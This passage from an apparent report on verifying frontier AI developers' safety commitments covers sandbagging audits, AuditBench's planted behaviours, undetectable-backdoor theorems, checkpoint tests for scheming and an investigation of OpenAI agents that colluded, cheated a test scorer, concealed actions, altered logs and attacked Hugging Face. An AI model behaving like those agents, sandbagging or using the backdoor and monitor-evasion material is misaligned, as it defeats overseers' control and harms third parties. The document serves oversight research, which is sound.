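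The UK AI Security Institute's game had a less encouraging result. Before the auditing team was allowed to fine-tune, it judged only one of the five models correctly. However, one of its probes pointed to the right answer. The team had trained these probes on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. Deception scores were high across many tests for one of the two underperforming models, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern.

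The team didn't trust this signal and relied mainly on transcripts and on prompts designed to improve the models' scores. It concluded that this underperforming model was the only one fit to deploy, and gave each of the three honest models a probability above 90% of sandbagging. One of those three was a copy of the small, honest model the team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing.

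Taylor and colleagues describe good reasons for the auditors' caution. The probes reacted to double negatives that the opposing team had planted as a distraction. One honest model looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversation. On the other underperforming model, the probe's scores made no sense. When the auditors told that model to do badly on purpose, its deception score did not rise, so they discarded the probe. Any verifier can run this check, but a probe that passes may still miss sandbagging that the model wasn't told to do.

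AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so such games can be repeated many times. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour.

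| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, without the format of a conversation | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening words the tester chose | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools that beat ordinary chat in the table are black-box tools, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than chat. White-box tools worked best on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent perform slightly worse. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

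White-box tools sometimes produced the right evidence, but the agent did not use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The tools were more successful with a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

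Steering models towards honesty did harm because it made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Tests that use steering to suppress evaluation awareness run a similar risk, since the steering itself might cause some of the misbehaviour. A verifier can check this by repeating the test while steering in a random direction at the same strength. If behaviour gets just as bad, reduced evaluation awareness is probably not the explanation.

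Black-box methods failed in both 2025 games but did best in AuditBench, partly because the organisers hid different things. A model that favours Russia will show it if the auditor asks the right question, so a tool that generates many questions is valuable. The model that misled the British team imitated a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Getting a model to write the user's next message was among the best methods in AuditBench, but the British team confirmed after the game that it would not have helped them.

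Black-box tools can also require more access than an ordinary chat window provides. The best tools in AuditBench require the verifier to choose how a reply begins or to remove the conversation format, so the verifier would have to ask the developer for an interface that allows this. Sheshadri and colleagues add that more capable agents may make better use of a tool's output, so white-box tools could look more valuable in a later comparison.

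Results also depend on which fault the organisers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI agent auditing medical models with hidden biases. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its score for finding age bias by 0.21. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that tools which find planted faults may not find faults that arise by accident. Brief training on a single behaviour can leave obvious traces in the activations, so a fault that developed gradually over a long training run may be harder to see.

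### Inspecting the training run

Training produces many versions of a model before the final one. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a developer trained a model, as well as the finished model. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own and hides this from its developers.

Apollo reasons that testers can catch a scheming model unless it is both careful about when it misbehaves and hard to understand from its reasoning. A model might acquire these properties only late in training. Testing a checkpoint, a copy saved halfway through training, could then reveal scheming that tests of the finished model would miss. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect at that stage, but is very uncertain.

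The easiest step is to test the checkpoints. A developer could run an outsider's tests on them and return the transcripts, or let the outsider query them directly. Apollo believes developers could start such tests immediately. It tried a version of this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later checkpoint did so 87% of the time.

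Checkpoint tests could also help verify commitment B. If a halfway checkpoint passes the biology test and the finished model fails it, the finished model may still have the ability but have learned to refuse. The verifier should therefore compare versions without trained refusals. This is much easier than judging the finished model in isolation, because the verifier has a specific drop in score to explain.

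Tests of checkpoints can't show whether training rewarded a bad behaviour, so Apollo Research wants outsiders to inspect the training examples, the practice tasks and their scoring, and the model's attempts at those tasks. One faulty set of examples is easy to remove, but the problem is much harder to fix if hundreds of practice tasks each reward a little deception. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the diagnosis that a set of examples is at fault.

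Apollo also proposes reviewing the developer's decisions during training. Staff often change a training run when they notice something wrong. Under this proposal, they would record what they saw and how they responded. Even if each change is sensible on its own, the model may learn to hide a problem if staff keep responding to alarming reasoning by training it on more pleasant reasoning. With such a record, METR could have checked Anthropic's first answer in the 2025 review, which was that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning.

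Developers already do some of this work internally. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview but had "not quantified the effectiveness" of its checks. Those checks missed some faulty practice tasks until the model had trained on them. OpenAI investigated its own training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. Three outside researchers reviewed the incident for METR, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that part.

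The main practical obstacle is that training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Alternatively, the outsider could write instructions for an AI grader, and the developer could run it on its own data and return the scores. These inspections can take place during training, unlike tests of a finished model, so they need not delay a release.

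Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers agreeing to them. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test correctly for scheming during training, or how much intervention by staff is too much. Without standards for either, a verifier would struggle to judge from an inspection whether the developer had followed its plan. The exception is when the plan includes a specific promise about training, such as never to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. The training record is then the best evidence available of whether the developer kept that promise.

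### Immature tools

An auditor's evidence has to convince other people. In the British game, the auditors could win only if a referee also found their evidence sufficiently clear. Probes did badly on this point. Even after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming, they thought it would have been hard to justify high confidence in the probes.

Taylor and colleagues also tried other white-box methods at that stage. Sparse autoencoders revealed some suspicious features, but the researchers could not tell whether auditors who did not already know which models were underperforming would have avoided false accusations. They also added random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the underperformance, but this took great effort and cast suspicion on honest models too. Because the trial and final games involved only one auditing team and ten models, the researchers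 could not estimate error rates for any method.

A verifier would need those error rates to claim 95% confidence that a model is not sandbagging. Until researchers can supply them for frontier models, white-box findings are most useful as leads for further testing. If a probe suggests that a model could have correctly answered questions it got wrong, the verifier can fine-tune it on a few correct answers and see whether its score rises.

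### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools would not let a verifier find every backdoor (hidden trigger). Cryptographers have proved that some are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. One version of this backdoor works for any model and relies on a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge. The altered digits contain a signature, and the model changes its decision when the signature is valid. A bank that can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one application that the backdoored model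 treats differently from the same model without the backdoor.

Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed other backdoors for two simple kinds of network that use random numbers in training. The dishonest company uses the agreed method and data but chooses the random numbers to plant the backdoor. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient program can tell these numbers from numbers chosen honestly. One backdoor relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network of points.

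*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of networks with many layers. In these networks, a fixed random first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The dishonest trainer builds a secret *z* into that layer, so that for any input *x* the outputs *M*(*x* + *z*) and *M*(*x*) are almost the same, even though the inputs are far apart. This could make a security system treat a suspicious input like a harmless one.

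The backdoor's strength is the smallest difference between outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve with any two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the trainer gets when using *z*. A ratio above 1 means the trainer can do something outsiders can't. The theorem shows that the ratio grows exponentially with the compression, *n*/*m*.

Honest and backdoored networks are almost identical statistically. For a layer that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the statistical distance between them is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. If the layer compresses 100 numbers into one, the distance is about 0.1. If a network were equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a detector with unlimited computing power could then identify which it was at most about 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.1/2). Honest networks also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly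 equal outputs. A dishonest trainer knows where to find these pairs, and inspecting the weights cannot reliably show whether anyone has that knowledge.

These theorems do not show that a frontier developer could hide such a backdoor today. Frontier language models learn their first layer in training, so the result by Bogdanov and colleagues does not cover them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to some language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues consider that construction far from practical, and it requires even honestly trained models to contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also report that outsiders without the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 can produce stronger attacks than the trainer can with it, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them.

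A new quantum attack does not undermine the lattice assumption behind the backdoors described above. Anthropic shared the attack in November 2026. It targets structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that the backdoors do not depend on. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment does not cover the planted clique problem. Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption only for their claim that outsiders cannot match the trainer, not for their statistical result.

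A verifier can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to every input works only if the verifier knows roughly how large the trigger is. Supervising the training would be more reliable. Since the white-box backdoors depend on specially chosen random numbers, the verifier could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the developer used them. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training alone, and they help much less when the developer also chooses the training method and data, as frontier developers do.

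## Review on the developer's premises

A developer can send a verifier documents, model access and even activations, but it can't send its working monitoring system, its access controls or the conversations among its staff. It could build a copy of an internal system for outsiders to test, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original. The copy would also soon be out of date, because developers constantly change their tools and permissions.

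Tests of a nearly finished model also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. The amount of harm depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

### What presence adds

On site, a verifier can check the same event against systems, staff and documents, and follow up a discrepancy within hours. Suppose the officer signed the memo for commitment E, which requires the officer's review before internal use, on 3 March. The verifier opens the system that launches internal models and finds that someone first ran the model on 20 February. It can ask the engineer responsible about the dates that afternoon. By email, this might take a week, and the company would have time to agree on an answer.

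Finding models that nobody mentioned is a harder part of commitment E. Every model in use occupies chips, so the verifier can use records of computing use to match each large job to a model that the officer reviewed. Any job without a match needs an explanation. This works only if the records are good, and Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own computing use. A developer with poor records could fail the check without having hidden anything.

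A verifier who attends meetings can also see whether decisions follow the written process, although staff may move sensitive discussions to channels the verifier can't access. In a live test, a simulated attack on a monitoring system can set off false alarms and disrupt real work. The developer can prevent this by labelling the verifier's traffic, but the staff who respond to alarms will then know which ones are tests and may act differently.

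The first such review at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR considered some of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that being on site helped the employee find them.

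OpenAI later worked with METR on a stress test of OpenAI's own monitoring. The two have preliminarily agreed on another, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited outside investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what the investigators found and what access they had.

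Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. They had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A search like that can miss agents whose involvement looked different. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the data set and later pointed out gaps in it. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August.

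On the last visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to catch every agent that had used the main message board. Together the overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the data. OpenAI raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

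The investigators gave preliminary answers to all seven questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What instructions did they have? | To complete hacking tasks using one specified weakness; other agents later sent them requests |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents set up the board on 8 July, attacked Hugging Face from 11 July and mostly stopped on 12 July |
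| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but wanted to help the group cheat the test's automatic scorer |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly to deceive the scorer |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on projects that no single agent could have completed |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat |

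An outsider who could only query the released models would have learned almost none of this. The second and third visits also mattered, because METR substantially revised its report after each one. If the investigators had left after two days as planned, they would have based their conclusions on less than a quarter as many transcripts as they ended up with.

To check whether the final set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure; if 90 messages had a match, the true share could be about six percentage points higher or lower. Any verifier with a second record of the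 same events can use this method.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents did, but could not rerun the events with different instructions to see what would have stopped the attack. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for any further data.

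The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agreement omitted three questions from a list METR had recently published for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI added the question about the test.

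The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains very little about whether OpenAI followed its plan. To check a promise like commitment E, a verifier would want to know whether anyone had reviewed the research model's risks before staff started using it. None of the seven questions covered this. The closest was whether the models were in internal use or only in testing, and the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's statement that this was a research model not intended for production.

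There was also too much material for the investigators to read in full. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. If every transcript had been that long, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years to finish them, and many were several times longer. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

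METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A verifier could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis, if the developer allows a rival's model to read its transcripts.

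OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

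The investigators knew that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they disclosed that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Charnock and colleagues make a separate criticism, that limited access and capacity constrained the investigation. Both problems probably affected the report's coverage and tone more than its main findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI.

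### Checking the logs

METR estimates that agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a verifier has to check logs before relying on them. The investigators found alterations that were small experiments and easy to spot. They also looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but that assurance does not cover changes the agents may have made. The usual advice to prefer records that their author could not easily change now applies to AI models as well as staff. A verifier should ask which accounts can edit each log and whether any AI agent can use one of those accounts.

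The best check is a record kept somewhere the agents could not reach. Hugging Face, for example, reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with this. In an ordinary audit, the verifier could draw a random sample of logged actions and look for each one in the network records. It should also check network records against the log to find actions the log is missing.

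The date of the copy also matters, because agents could have altered the message board before it was copied. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but according to a talk the company gave, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running it by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, partly because they had little reason to. A plan could avoid this doubt by requiring staff to copy the relevant logs to separate storage as soon as they detect an incident.

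### Testing the security of the weights

Commitment D, to protect the weights against a named class of attacker, most clearly requires a visit. Charnock and colleagues include weight storage and access controls among the systems that an evaluator on site could inspect. However, they focus on the risks from AI agents inside the company, and they know of no trial of even the related task of reviewing the security controls on those agents. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security breach. The methods below therefore come from standard practice in computer security, and nobody has yet shown how well they work in an outside review of a frontier developer.

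The verifier would start by finding every copy of the weights, including those on training machines, on servers that handle customer requests and in backups. For each copy, it would get the list of accounts that can read it from the access-control system itself, not from staff. If the company says that 40 people can copy the weights, but the system lists 40 people and 25 automated accounts, the verifier has to find out who controls the automated accounts. It can also pick a few people who left the company or changed jobs in the past year and check when they lost access.

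Next, skilled testers try to steal the model weights, with the starting position and resources of the attacker named in the plan. If the developer promises protection against criminal groups, the testers might start outside the network. If it promises protection against a dishonest employee, they should start with an ordinary employee's laptop and account. The target can be a decoy file of the same size as the weights, stored under the same protections, so that a successful theft does no damage.

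The test should also measure how quickly the company notices, so only a few managers should know about it in advance. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte and the network lets out at most 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes about 28 hours. A security team that stops the transfer after an hour has lost less than 4% of the file, while a team that reviews its alerts only once a week may lose all of it. An attacker can avoid triggering an alert by copying more slowly, so the verifier needs to know the alert threshold as well as the maximum speed.

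If the testers manage to carry out a theft, they disprove the company's claim, but a failed attempt, like a failed search for a jailbreak, is evidence only about attackers no better than the testers. If five good testers tried for a month and failed, that would be reasonable evidence that ordinary criminals would fail too, but weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would.

The July incident suggests that the developer's own model is a possible attacker, which a plan may not name. The agents gained administrator rights inside OpenAI, although METR's report does not say that they reached any weights. If commitment D covers only human attackers, a developer could comply with it while giving its agents enough access to copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest instructing capable models to try to escape from agents' isolated environments, and checking whether agents can obtain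 passwords or computing power beyond what their tasks require. A verifier could add the decoy file to that test.

### Embedded evaluators

An assessor on a short visit sees a company's systems only as they are that week. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company for an extended period, with access like an employee's. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the AI field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host such evaluators. He promised them desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

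An open letter followed on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control. The company does not own them, is not a significant customer and does not make payment depend on their findings.
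- Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can remove only sensitive information of certain kinds, within a time limit.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
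- Evaluators get the same relevant access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The terms of the Hugging Face investigation would not have met these conditions, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information and the investigators could not search its systems directly. Many signatories have a stake in the matter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) notes that METR belongs to the coalition behind the letter. Several signatories run organisations that could supply embedded evaluators. But most of the conditions restrict evaluators as well as developers, and some evaluators could lose money under the rule against other significant business with the host.

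OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its safety plan.

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations that would work inside it:

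| Organisation | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Use the models' internals to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own checks missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
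| Transluce | Review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

These tasks concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch any that don't. The tasks could produce strong evidence about OpenAI's safety claims, but reviewing weight security would require a different assignment.

Transluce's access falls well short of an employee's, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the two as "not comparable". OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. That restriction would be a serious problem for a promise like commitment E, which covers models in internal use before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security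 Committee, an oversight body under the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, contain a different restriction. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

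Critics focused on evaluators' contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

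The list is a bigger problem for checking compliance than for studying a model. An employee who knows that the officer signed the memo without reading it is unlikely to tell a verifier if the company will find out. The lack of Slack access matters less if the verifier can request messages about a particular decision, because most employee messages have nothing to do with the plan.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but judges that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That judgment seems right. Mowshowitz also compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that mainly helps the developer's researchers may do valuable safety work, but is poorly placed to confirm that the developer kept its promises.

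### Depth and dependence

An embedded evaluator may see almost everything, while a tester with an ordinary customer account sees little. But unlike the tester, the embedded evaluator needs the developer's goodwill, because the developer decides who comes in, what they can open and whether they return. If developers invite evaluators only when they expect good results, the published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is. Evaluators who stay a long time may also come to think like the developer's staff. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

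Other industries have resident inspectors too. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A slaughterhouse can't legally operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors work for the government, so the company has far less power to choose them or send them away. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their evaluators voluntarily, and even under Illinois's law the developer will hire its own auditor.

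While evaluators depend on developers for access, they can at least disclose this dependence. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then distinguish a system that passed inspection from one that nobody was allowed to inspect. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research likewise treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded placements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

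The best length for a verifier's stay depends on the commitment being checked. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because AI developers change their systems quickly. A continuous presence suits commitments on monitoring and model behaviour, but few organisations are qualified to do this work, and a permanent team at every developer would take most of their staff. For commitment E, a verifier could visit whenever a new model enters internal use, if it can reliably find out when that happens. For commitment D, unannounced visits a few times a year may be better than a permanent presence. A company that knows the date of an inspection can remove surplus accounts the week before, and a security team that works beside the testers every day may learn to recognise the testers.

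## Confidentiality and security objections and ways to meet them

An outsider with an employee's access to an AI company can do as much damage as an employee, whether by copying the weights, taking trade secrets to a rival or losing a laptop full of test results. Developers cite these dangers when they limit what outsiders see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes its members' approach to outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper supports such assessment "in appropriate contexts", but would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they had shown they could protect it.

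It is hard to say in advance what is necessary. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack went back twice for more transcripts because the first set had gaps. The forum also concedes, in favour of deeper access, that documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work and may not match how it works in use. It excludes regulatory compliance from its scope, so its cautions about testing a model do not automatically apply to reading a memo.

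### Matching risks to kinds of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out which risks each kind of access creates. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

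Their matrix sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings that matter most for an audit, with a dash where the risk does not apply:

| Access | Theft of the model | Copying of its methods | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
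|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

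Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that queries and test results are the least risky. They warn that stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation make every other risk worse. Developers can easily address the open accounts by making them expire automatically.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe what each kind of access makes possible, and a developer still has to judge how likely a vetted verifier is to misuse it. Queries, for example, get a high rating for getting past safeguards, but every customer can already send them. Fine-tuning gets a high rating for tampering, but a verifier can fine-tune a separate copy that no customer uses and the developer deletes afterwards.

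The matrix has no row for minutes, memos or interviews, so a developer cannot use it to justify withholding them. They make up most of the evidence for commitment A (the listed tests) and commitment E (the officer's review before internal use).

### Theft and copying of the model

The most serious security objection is that the weights could be stolen, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy and the thief can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without adequate controls, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

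This is a strong argument against sending a verifier the weights, and for strict rules for anyone who works on the machines that store them. It is not an argument against showing a verifier documents in a reading room, letting it interview staff or giving it activations through an interface. Few outsiders get the weights in any case. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. They say some evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but these are mainly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

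A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. This objection applies to black-box and grey-box access, and to any transcripts a verifier takes away.

Customers can also attempt distillation, so a verifier adds risk mainly through access that customers lack, such as unreleased models, the probabilities of output words and the model's raw reasoning. Word probabilities can even reveal some of the weights, and Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial model by querying it. Apollo Research wants raw reasoning in bulk for its tests of training checkpoints and accepts that this puts the developer's intellectual property at risk. *Frontier AI Oversight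 and Governance* reports that, to limit this risk, Apollo proposes to work on machines the developer controls, with a cap on how fast data can leave them.

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on the commitment. The 299 queries that can support commitment C, the 1% limit on safeguard failures, would be of little use for training a rival model, while millions of pages of raw reasoning would be much more useful.

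### Training methods and evaluators who change jobs

Developers may also object that an audit could reveal how they train their models, and a competitor that learned this might not need the weights. The objection applies to training data, code and logs, and to unguarded conversations with the staff who write them. It is harder to meet than the objection about stolen weights, because a security team can notice a terabyte of weights leaving the network, but a good training method may be short enough for a visitor to remember.

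Much of an audit does not require training secrets. The evidence for commitments A and D, such as dated test results and lists of who can copy the weights, reveals little about how the company trained the model. Training details matter more for commitment B, the biological threshold, because the verifier may have to check whether training led the model to hide an ability. The verifier also needs these details if the plan includes a commitment about training itself.

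Developers also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about this in their talks on embedded evaluators. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at once.

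The worry about leaks is reasonable for anyone working inside the company, but much weaker for a tester who only sends queries. It also applies to the company's own staff. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models. Apollo Research points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle comparably valuable information.

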